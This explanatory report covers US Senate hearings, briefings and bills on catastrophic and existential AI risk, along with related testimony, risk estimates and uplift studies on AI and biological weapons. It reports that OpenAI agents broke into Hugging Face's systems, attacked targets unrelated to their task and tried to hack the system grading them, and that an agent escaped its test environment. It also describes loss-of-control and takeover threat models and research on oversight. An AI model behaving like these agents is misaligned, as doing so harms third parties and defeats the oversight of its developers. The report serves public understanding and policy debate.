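# Catastrophic and existential AI risk before the US Senate: the dangers named and the policy response

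## How Congress hears warnings, and what "catastrophic" and "existential" mean

Since 2023, US senators, the heads of AI companies and AI researchers have warned that advanced artificial intelligence could kill people on a very large scale or end human control over the future. They have given these warnings at Senate hearings, in closed briefings and in written statements, and senators have written bills in response to some of them. Other experts think the worst scenarios are far-fetched, or that Congress should deal first with the harm AI already does. The two sides often use the same words for harms that differ in size and in who or what would cause them.

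### Frontier models and the scale of harm

Most of the warnings concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of work, such as writing text, producing images or operating a computer. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, so only a few companies do it.

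Legislators who want to regulate these models often identify them by the amount of computation used in training, which a developer can count before anyone has tested what the model can do. But this is a rough measure. Bengio and colleagues found that recent gains came increasingly from refining models after their initial training and from letting them compute for longer while they answer, and a count of training computation leaves out the latter. Models also keep advancing, so a fixed threshold that covers a handful of models in one year may cover many ordinary ones a few years later.

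Catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that causes mass casualties or very large-scale damage; statutes set their own numerical thresholds. If a terrorist group used an AI model to help make and release a pathogen that killed tens of thousands of people, that would be a catastrophe, but humanity would survive and could recover.

Existential risk is narrower and graver than catastrophic risk. In *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, written for a 2023 forum on doomsday scenarios, Omaar, an analyst at a technology policy think tank, defined existential harms as those that would annihilate humanity or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The standard example is a superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work, that takes control of governments and industry and never gives it back. Even if everyone survived, the loss would count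 as existential because it was permanent. Omaar used this definition but did not believe in these scenarios, comparing them to the old fear that a particle accelerator would create a black hole and destroy the Earth.

Present harm is harm that AI already causes or helps cause. One example is sexual deepfakes, which are realistic fake images of real people. Bengio and colleagues described sexual deepfakes and AI-assisted fraud as well documented, but noted that systematic data on how often they happen remains limited.

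Some cases fall between present harm and catastrophic risk. In July 2026 AI agents (systems that act with limited human oversight) from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, gained unauthorised access to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Daniel Kokotajlo, who once forecast AI progress for OpenAI and now leads a small research nonprofit, told senators that about a thousand agents took part (Kokotajlo 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). The break-in was a present harm and nowhere near a catastrophe, but the gravest warnings also describe large numbers of AI systems acting without permission. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term "loss of control" for AI that operates outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it, and a break-in that ended does not meet that standard. How much weight it deserves as a warning depends on whether more capable agents would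 fail in the same way, and whether people could still stop them.

### Misuse, accident and structural harm

Harms of the same size can have different causes. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, distinguished three kinds of cause, largely by what someone would have to change to prevent the harm.

Misuse occurs when a person uses AI to do harm, and preventing it means changing that person's motives or cutting off their access. An accident occurs when the system behaves in a way nobody intended, and the engineers who build and test it are mainly responsible for preventing this. Loss of control is the extreme form of accident, in which the system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot reliably stop or correct it.

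Structural harm has no single culprit. It arises when a technology changes the situation that people or states face, so that even careful people make dangerous choices. Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrated this with the European railways before the First World War. The trains ran as designed, but their interlocking timetables pushed governments towards fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation. This may have helped cause the war, though historians still debate it. AI could have a similar effect on nuclear deterrence, which depends on a country's ability to strike back after an attack. If AI helped a rival track a country's submarines and missiles, that country's leaders might fear losing this ability and escalate first in a crisis. This could happen even if AI played no part in the fighting that followed.

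Real cases can fit more than one category. When one of Uber's self-driving cars killed someone in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad compared with its competitors. The death was an accident made more likely by commercial pressure.

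Negligence is even harder to classify. A company that releases a system it has good reason to distrust doesn't intend harm, but "accident" may sound too forgiving. In a comment on the online essay *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that the word does imply blame when a company has put a product on the market, and gave the Boeing 737 MAX as an example.

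The Hugging Face break-in has raised the question, in Washington and in court, of whether to blame the AI system or its developer. A Senate subcommittee held a hearing on the break-in on 30 September 2026 titled "Rogue AI", which implies that the machine was at fault. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reported that an advocacy group had sued OpenAI the day before the hearing, under California's computer-access law. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit" but acknowledged that the breach was serious. Senator Josh Hawley, the Missouri Republican who chaired the hearing, also held the company responsible, taking the view that developers should pay for damage their systems cause.

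### What a hearing can and cannot do

At a hearing, a committee of senators questions witnesses, usually in public. Each witness submits a written statement and gives a shorter one aloud. The Congressional Research Service's *Types of Committee Hearings* (2026), a guide by Congress's nonpartisan researchers, distinguishes four kinds. Legislative hearings gather information for a bill, oversight hearings review how the executive branch carries out policy, investigative hearings look into alleged wrongdoing, and confirmation hearings examine the president's nominees. These kinds can overlap. Hawley's hearing examined a particular incident, but he also used it, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), to pitch a liability bill he had not yet introduced.

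Witnesses can testify only if the committee invites them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026), staff identify candidates and often interview them, and the chair usually sends the formal letter. Committees generally try to represent a range of views, but they may invite people from one side only. Except on the Appropriations Committee, minority party members have a right to call their own witnesses on at least one day of a hearing if a majority of them ask the chair in time. They seldom invoke it formally because the two parties usually agree on the witness list. Since committees select their witnesses, the number of worried scientists on a panel doesn't show how common that worry is among scientists.

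Someone who declines an invitation may receive a subpoena, a legal order to appear. In some committees the chair and the senior minority member can authorise one together, while others require a majority vote. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined to appear at the September hearing, according to Hawley.

Senators rely heavily on what witnesses tell them, partly because they have little chance to try the technology themselves. McDaniel (2026) reported in *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* that Senate offices could use chatbots such as ChatGPT but were not authorised to use the more advanced tools at the centre of the debate.

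A hearing can draw attention to a danger and put testimony on the record. *Senate Committee Hearings* (Heitshusen, 2026) notes that the record may also include witnesses' answers to follow-up questions and letters from people who did not appear. But a hearing does not change the law, and the committee does not have to draft or approve a bill afterwards. A bill does not normally need a hearing to advance.

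Congress also hears warnings in closed meetings. Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a private briefing for members of both parties on 16 September 2026. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) lists among the speakers the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face incident. The same week, Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, asked the administration for a classified briefing on its testing of powerful models and its preparations for AI-enabled cyberattacks, according to *Schumer seeks classified Senate briefing on AI risks and China* (2026). Officials can share secret evidence at a classified briefing, but the public cannot check it and can judge only what senators choose to repeat.

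### From a bill to a law

A senator who wants to act on a warning introduces a bill. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), it then normally faces these steps, and many bills take a different route or stop early:

| Step | Who decides | What the bill needs |
|---|---|---|
| Committee | The chair, who picks the few bills that get a markup (a meeting to vote on changes) | A majority of the committee |
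| Reaching the Senate floor | Usually the majority leader, who proposes what to take up | Unanimous consent, or a vote to proceed that in practice takes 60 senators' support |
| Ending debate | The whole Senate | Three-fifths of senators, usually 60 |
| Final Senate vote | The whole Senate | A simple majority |
| The other chamber | The House of Representatives | Agreement on an identical text |
| Signature | The president, within ten days, not counting Sundays | A signature, or two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto |

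The Senate can act quickly by unanimous consent. A senator asks the chamber to take up a measure or pass it at once, and the request succeeds unless another senator objects. If one does, supporters must either negotiate or start cloture, the slow procedure for ending debate. Sixteen senators sign a motion, the Senate votes on it two days of session later, and up to 30 more hours of consideration follow. A bill with majority support can fail because leaders will not spend that much time on it.

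AI bills have had trouble both getting introduced and getting a vote. In September 2026, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported doubts that negotiators would introduce a joint bill before the November election. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, described Hawley and the Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressing congressional leaders to hold a vote on their bill.

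Four Senate committees matter most:

- **Judiciary** handles courts and much of the law on liability. Its technology subcommittee held an early hearing on AI regulation in July 2023.
- **Commerce, Science, and Transportation** handles technology policy and oversees the Commerce Department, whose Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluates AI models.
- **Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs** covers domestic security and the running of federal agencies. Hawley held the "Rogue AI" hearing in its subcommittee on disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census, an unlikely home for the subject, but chairs have wide latitude. Only the full committee can send a bill to the floor.
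- **Intelligence** oversees the spy agencies and does much of its work in secret.

The Senate usually refers a bill to one committee, based on the bill's main subject. A bill about lawsuits and a bill about technical standards may respond to the same warning but go to different committees, and either committee's chair can decline to take up the bill.

### Preemption

States pass their own AI laws, so a federal bill also raises the question of preemption, or whether federal law will override state laws on the same subject. The Constitution's Supremacy Clause gives Congress the power to override them. Adkins and Pepper (2023), in *Federal Preemption*, explained that a statute can do this expressly or by implication. The law firm Benesch describes two implied forms. Field preemption applies when federal rules are so pervasive that they leave the states no room to regulate, and conflict preemption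 applies when a state law contradicts federal law or frustrates its aims. The firm's lawyers concluded that a president cannot directly override state AI laws by executive order.

If Congress preempts state AI laws, it could replace them with a stricter national rule, a weaker one or none. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz tried to attach a moratorium on state AI laws to a budget bill, and the Senate rejected it 99 to 1 (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). A senator may therefore favour one national standard in principle and still vote against a particular attempt to preempt state laws.

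### Five dangers

Senators, companies and statutes divide up the dangers in different ways. At the July 2023 hearing, the Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2023) records, Blumenthal imagined a superhuman AI that might develop a pandemic virus on its own or decide on its own who should not be president, which runs weapons, politics and loss of control together. Companies set out in their own safety frameworks which dangers they will test for. The European Union's AI Act uses "systemic risk" for large-scale harm from general-purpose models, while Bengio and colleagues use the same phrase for the effects of widespread AI use on work and human autonomy. Five dangers recur under these various headings:

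- **Weapons of mass destruction:** AI helps someone make or use chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.
- **Cyberattacks:** people using AI, or AI agents themselves, break into or disable systems that society depends on.
- **Political destabilisation:** AI helps to manipulate the public, undermine elections or push states towards conflict.
- **Loss of control:** AI systems act against their operators' wishes, and the operators cannot reliably stop or correct them.
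- **Unforeseen risks:** new abilities or uses cause severe harm of a kind that nobody had thought to test for.

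## What AI company leaders and researchers have told legislators

The heads of AI companies began warning the Senate about their own technology in May 2023, about six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Their warnings have since become graver and more specific. In 2023 Altman told senators that AI could do serious harm and asked them to regulate it. By November 2026 he and his main rival were proposing limits on how fast or how far their own models should advance.

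### Testimony and statements in 2023 and 2024

Altman testified on 16 May 2023 before the Judiciary Committee's technology subcommittee, which Blumenthal chaired. Blumenthal read Altman's old remark that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind. Altman answered about jobs. Another witness, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, pointed out that Altman still hadn't told the senators his worst fear. Altman then said, without mentioning extinction, that the industry might "cause significant harm to the world", and that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong".

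He proposed a new federal agency that would license the most capable models and could revoke those licences. He also wanted audits by outside experts and safety tests, including tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape its developer's control.

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers signed it, as did Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic (which makes the Claude models) and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The organisers kept it short so that people who disagreed about much else could sign. Signatories took the risk of extinction seriously, but their signatures do not show how likely they thought it was. The statement also gives no date and does not specify how AI would kill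 everyone or what governments should do about it. Nearly three years later Sanders cited the statement and complained that the Senate had held "no serious discussion" of the threat, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* (2026).

In July 2023 Amodei warned Blumenthal's subcommittee about a narrower danger, biological weapons. On 17 September 2024 the subcommittee heard from people who had left the companies. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who had voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, said that many people inside the leading companies thought the technology they were trying to build could, at worst, cause human extinction. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, said that AI able to match people at most economically valuable work could arrive in as little as three years. He had resigned because he no longer trusted the company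 to handle such AI responsibly.

Saunders also told the senators that, for long periods, he and hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed OpenAI's access controls and stolen its most advanced models. Unlike a forecast, this claim is about past security at one company, and an investigator with access to the company's records could check it.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, posted on X that he had resigned from Anthropic and was leaving the industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage when a model learns from vast amounts of data. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* quoted him as saying that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He also wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it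 "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

Several of his colleagues, who were in a position to know what AI developers believe, confirmed that last claim. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team (alignment is the work of making AI systems behave as people intend), called Coxon "correct". "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," he wrote, according to Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026). He added that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026). Samuel Marks, another Anthropic employee, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction and that it "could happen in the next few years".

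These posts show that some people with inside knowledge hold the belief, but not how many do or how likely they think extinction is, since "could" is compatible with a 1% chance or a 50% one. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, had signed a petition in July asking the US government to help pace the automation of AI development, but people can favour a slower pace without expecting extinction.

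Reuters found that the posts drew a broader reaction in Washington than earlier warnings from company staff, including from some lawmakers who seldom speak forcefully about AI. But *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) quotes an anonymous senior Democrat on one committee as saying of Coxon, "I think he's wrong". The Democrat added that people who bring extreme predictions usually lose credibility. President Donald Trump said on 13 September that "very negative forces" were raising things that "won't happen".

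### The calls to slow down

Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) on his personal website. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," he wrote. He gave two reasons for changing his mind.

Amodei thought recursive self-improvement, in which AI does a growing share of the work of building the next generation of AI, had sped up progress drastically since about the summer and could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems. He also cited the Hugging Face break-in, in which OpenAI's agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded their performance. The damage was small, and he said similar but less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic. But he worried that within six to twelve months a more capable but equally misaligned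 swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

This warning is more testable than the 2023 statement because it describes an event and a period. It is still hard to refute, because if no such attack has happened by September 2027, Amodei could reply that the agents were capable of it but better safeguards had stopped them.

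He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
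3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei was not asking companies to stop training models. He thought the calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. Researchers could learn a great deal from current models, and he believed that even an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk if they used it for alignment.

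His rivals agreed within days. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, wrote, "Dario is right," and Altman wrote that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier". Musk made no specific commitment, but Altman said that OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Altman welcomed a federal framework of safety standards but said that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to act. He added that pacing did not mean stopping, as Constantin reported in *Sam Altman* (2026).

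Altman told the UN Security Council in September that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reported on 23 September that technology chief executives were urging the UN to act. That same day, Sanders proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, which the executives' companies were trying to build.

On 30 November 2026 both companies went further. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presented the limits as a way to preserve human control. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the limits would loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a company would have to show it had enough safeguards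 before passing each one. OpenAI suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Altman and Brockman did not say where to set the first limit, who would check that companies obeyed it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

In his second essay, published the same day, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. It would also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, noted that Amodei had previously called for 60 days.

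### What the stated probabilities mean

Some of those who warn of catastrophe estimate its probability. Senators most often hear Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance that AI will wipe out humanity. Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his early work on neural networks.

Hinton's estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction is a personal judgement of how likely he believes it is. An insurer can base the chance of a house fire on records of past fires, but there are no past extinctions by AI to count. Such a judgement can be better or worse informed, but it did not come from an experiment, and humanity's survival would not show that he was wrong.

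Sanders asked four researchers about Hinton's range at a panel in the Capitol on 29 April 2026. All four agreed that warnings like Hinton's were not overstated, and Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought the risk from unregulated development was "likely to be a lot higher than 20%". Broadband Breakfast and the Institute for AI International Governance's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026) both describe a public panel that Sanders convened himself, so Tegmark was Sanders's guest, not a committee witness. An automated summary, Citizen Portal's *Experts tell Senate HELP committee unchecked AI development could threaten humanity* (2026), instead lists the event as a session of the Senate health committee and does not name Tegmark.

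The figures in circulation are less alike than they look:

| Who | Figure | Outcome | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, December 2024 | 10 to 20% | Human extinction | Thirty years |
| Amodei, September 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | Open-ended |
| Tegmark, April 2026 | "A lot higher than 20%" | Collapse of civilisation if AI stays unregulated | Open-ended |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | Over 10% | Human extinction | This decade |

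Hubinger's figure comes from a personal blog, paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026). It is close to Hinton's but covers a much shorter period. If the risk were the same every year, Hinton's range would come to less than 1% a year and Hubinger's figure to about 3%. Neither man necessarily thinks the risk is constant, but a legislator would be wrong to read the two estimates as agreeing. Amodei's 25% is even harder to use, since "really, really badly" could mean extinction or something much milder.

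Survey answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers how likely human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power was. The median answer was 5% for such an outcome caused by future AI advances, and 10% for one caused by humans being unable to control the AI. The second outcome is one way for the first to happen, so it cannot be more likely. Many respondents had evidently not worked out a precise number before they were asked for one.

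An estimate of AI risk is more credible if it names the outcome and the period it covers. It should also state what it assumes about policy, because the risk depends partly on what people do. Amodei made this point in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he rejected the idea that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster. Probabilities can still be useful to legislators, who would learn most from two estimates, one with a proposed law in place and one without it.

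An estimate also deserves more weight if its author sets out the steps behind it and has measured some of them. Tegmark told the panel that a paper from his team supported his higher figure. He appears to have meant *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, in which he and three colleagues studied how well a weaker AI system can supervise a stronger one in simple games. At one large gap in ability, they estimated that the weaker system would succeed in about 52% of debates but only about 10% of games that involved finding a flaw hidden in computer code. These results measure one part of the problem. Using them to estimate the probability of catastrophe requires assuming that developers will rely on this kind of supervision, that it will fail in the same way outside the games, and that its failure will lead to disaster.

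A forecaster's record on nearer-term questions also helps, though it can mislead. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events, to estimate the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The experts' median was 3% and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. Both groups underestimated AI's progress in mathematics, the superforecasters by more. That is a reason to trust the superforecasters' low figure less, but a forecaster who underestimates how fast AI will improve may still be right that people will keep control of it.

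Similar numbers from ten people count as fewer than ten separate pieces of evidence if those people work together and read the same arguments. Hubinger and Marks are colleagues. Hinton and Tegmark work outside the companies and so don't share their incentives, but they belong to the same long-running debate. Stan listed both as speakers at Sanders's private briefing in September.

### Do companies exaggerate the danger?

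Many critics think that AI companies talk about catastrophe because it pays. Amodei himself acknowledged that his advocacy had brought accusations of hype and of regulatory capture, which occurs when companies shape the rules for their own benefit. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI companies profit when people believe their products are dangerously powerful. The belief attracts publicity and investment, and it can lead to rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow.
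2. The companies' leaders know this.
3. They therefore describe the danger as greater than they really think it is.
4. Legislators cannot easily check what they say.
5. So legislators should give the warnings little weight.

There is plenty of evidence that AI companies have a motive to emphasize the dangers of AI. The licensing agency that Altman proposed in 2023 would have cost a new company more, relative to its size, than it would have cost OpenAI, although he told senators that the rules should spare small firms. ABC News reported in September 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI were both heading for potentially record-breaking stock market listings, although OpenAI had said it would not list that year. Investors may pay more for a company that seems close to building the most powerful technology in history. But talk of extinction can also frighten customers and help people who want to sue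 the company or ban its product.

A motive to exaggerate does not prove exaggeration. The resignations count against the charge, because people who were only promoting their employer's products would not be willing to lose their equity. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that Coxon gave up his equity when he left. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he told her. Kokotajlo, who later testified on the loss of control, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it. He expected the refusal to cost him equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth, though OpenAI later said it would not take such equity back.

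But giving up money shows that someone is sincere, and sincere people can be mistaken. Those who leave in protest are also likely to be more worried than those who stay, and Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months. The posts by Hubinger and Marks are useful because both still worked there when they publicly supported Coxon, who had just accused the company of acting irresponsibly.

AI companies have not lobbied consistently for heavy rules, as they should have if they wanted such rules to crush small competitors. Altman asked for licensing in 2023, but *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by June 2026 he was urging lawmakers to reject a requirement for government approval before release and to fund testing by the Commerce Department instead. In 2024 OpenAI opposed a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to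 adopt safety plans, but in September 2026, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, it called for mandatory national safety requirements.

This record better fits a different suspicion, that companies prefer to discuss danger in general terms while resisting specific rules that would bind them. Aronoff (2026) argued in *Sam Altman's Personal Feelings About AI Are a Huge Distraction* that technology executives benefit when the public discusses their opinions and moral character instead of how to regulate their companies. This argument could be right even if every warning were accurate, because it is about the warnings drawing attention away from regulation.

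Amodei's positions are harder to explain by self-interest. In his November essay he opposed a federal law that would broadly override state safety rules, and wrote that obeying AI legislation should not protect a company from negligence suits. Both positions could cost Anthropic money. A critic might object that a large company can bear such costs more easily than a small one, though the same objection could be made to almost any safety rule.

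If the companies' leaders believe that AI may kill everyone, their continued race to build it needs explaining. One explanation is that they don't believe it. Another is that each company expects less careful rivals to carry on if it stops, so stopping alone would achieve little and lose the company its influence. Amodei gives a version of the second explanation. He thinks that pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He also thinks that a leading company can draw its competitors towards safer practices.

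That reasoning is coherent but also convenient, since it justifies what a company that cared only about profit would do anyway. A fairer test is how much the companies give up when caution hurts their business. In September, OpenAI temporarily stopped training its most capable models after an agent escaped from its test environment, and said that this had come "at a real competitive cost". Anthropic has delayed a model by at least six weeks. A pure publicity campaign would not require these sacrifices, but they are small compared with the danger the companies describe.

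Self-interest may also lead executives to play down the danger. Amodei wrote that with the right choices people can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replied that Amodei has to take this position because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy of racing to the front to set a good example. Self-interest could therefore lead a company both to exaggerate how powerful its models will be and to understate how hard they will be to control. A senator who discounts everything the companies say would correct only for the exaggeration.

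Some of Anthropic's harshest critics take the danger seriously. On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the 2023 extinction statement, organised another that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. The organisers also pointed to Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its commitments to pause unilaterally. By 24 November more than 1,000 people had signed, from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster. Such a mixed group cannot have agreed on how great the danger is, but they all objected to the gap between what Anthropic says and what it does.

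Employees' private concerns seem much the same as the public warnings. On 24 November Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. According to Axios, both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

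A company that wanted only to sell its products would have little reason to spread doubts about whether it could release them. A sceptic can reply that rumours of a model too powerful to release are excellent advertising. Senators cannot use these models, so they cannot settle the question themselves, but outside evaluators might be able to. Anthropic has begun to work with some under the plan Amodei set out in September, and their findings could show whether the fears are justified, if the company lets them publish.

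## Chemical, biological and nuclear weapons

Researchers can partly test the warning about weapons by giving volunteers an AI model and measuring how much it helps them. Most of this work concerns biological weapons because some germs spread from person to person, so a small release could in principle start a pandemic. A chemical weapon harms only the people exposed to it, and a nuclear weapon needs material that very few governments can make.

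### What "uplift" means

Uplift is how much more a person can achieve with an AI model than with other available tools. A model that repeats a textbook gives no uplift to someone who owns the textbook. Three questions about uplift are easy to confuse:

1. **Does the model know the facts?** Researchers set it exam questions and compare its score with those of experts.
2. **Does it help a novice more than a search engine does?** Researchers give one group the internet and another group the internet plus a model. Anthropic uses this comparison in its own trials because the internet is the alternative that people can reach most easily.
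3. **Does the help survive contact with a laboratory?** Novices there have to handle living cells and work out why an experiment failed.

Studies of whether AI helps novices often test them only on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), for example, recruited 10 people from fields such as English and philosophy and 47 with a scientific background, and tested them on eight sets of written questions and coding tasks. A study like this can show whether novices find better answers with AI, but not whether they could do the work in a laboratory.

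### The warnings of 2023

Amodei testified in July 2023 that some steps in making a biological weapon required knowledge that people could not find on Google or in textbooks, and that AI tools could already fill in some of them. Bartz, in *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack*, reported that Amodei did not think AI could yet help to build a weapon and called the danger a "medium-term" risk. Amodei saw a substantial risk that, if progress continued, AI would supply all the missing pieces and let many more people carry out large-scale attacks within two to three years, a period that ended in July 2026.

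A homeland security subcommittee discussed the same fear on 19 September 2023. Its chair, the New Hampshire Democrat Maggie Hassan, said Congress had paid less attention to catastrophic risks, such as AI helping terrorists develop unconventional weapons, than to other risks from AI. Mitt Romney of Utah, the senior Republican, said the frightening side of AI had "the edge" in his thinking.

According to KSL's *Sen. Mitt Romney says he is 'terrified about AI' at Senate hearing*, Romney said at an event in Utah the month before that about 100 scientists could then recreate the smallpox pathogen, but that with AI "a million people around the world" would be able to. He attributed this to a recent briefing and did not explain the basis for either number. In 2024 he and three other senators proposed a framework for federal oversight of such risks.

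The witnesses at the September hearing disagreed about how much AI mattered. According to the official transcript, *Advanced Technology* (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, 2023), Jeff Alstott of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, said that existing AI could already help terrorists with attacks that would cause pandemics. He expected the barriers to keep falling until one person could kill millions. But he told Hassan that RAND was still running an experiment to find out how much AI helped, and that he could not discuss the results. Dewey Murdick of Georgetown University thought the information barrier was "already extremely low" without AI, so other measures probably deserved higher priority.

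Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, said that the American biological weapons programme of the Second World War employed about 4,000 people, which officials at the time considered the minimum. In the 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to make biological weapons with only a handful of trained scientists. It failed, but it completed many of the steps. Allen was describing a decline in the resources needed for such work, which began long before chatbots and which AI might speed up.

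### From exam questions to the laboratory

RAND published its results in January 2024. Small teams playing attackers had planned a biological attack, some with an AI model and some with only the internet, and the researchers found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were. OpenAI ran a similar study with 100 people, half biologists with doctorates and half students. GPT-4 raised the accuracy of their answers by less than one point on a ten-point scale, which was also not statistically significant. These studies did not support Alstott's stronger statement, but they tested models that are now several generations old.

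By 2025 models clearly had the relevant factual knowledge. The Virology Capabilities Test, published that year by Götting and colleagues, asks about practical laboratory problems. Expert virologists scored about 22% on questions matched to their specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44%. Models were also becoming more useful for drafting plans. Anthropic gave volunteers up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a hypothetical biological weapon. In 2025 it estimated that those using its Claude Opus 4 model scored about two and a half times as high as those with only the internet.

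The best public evidence on laboratory work comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory over eight weeks. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Participants worked alone on five harmless tasks that together imitated the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

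Only 5.2% of the AI group completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, a difference of one person. The AI group did better at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%. Neither difference was statistically significant, though the second came close. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 procedural steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have reduced the novices' chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

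Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The models were good at step-by-step instructions but often wrong on one of the harder tasks, and a novice may not notice the errors. That could explain why a model can outscore virologists in an exam but not give a beginner a virologist's skills.

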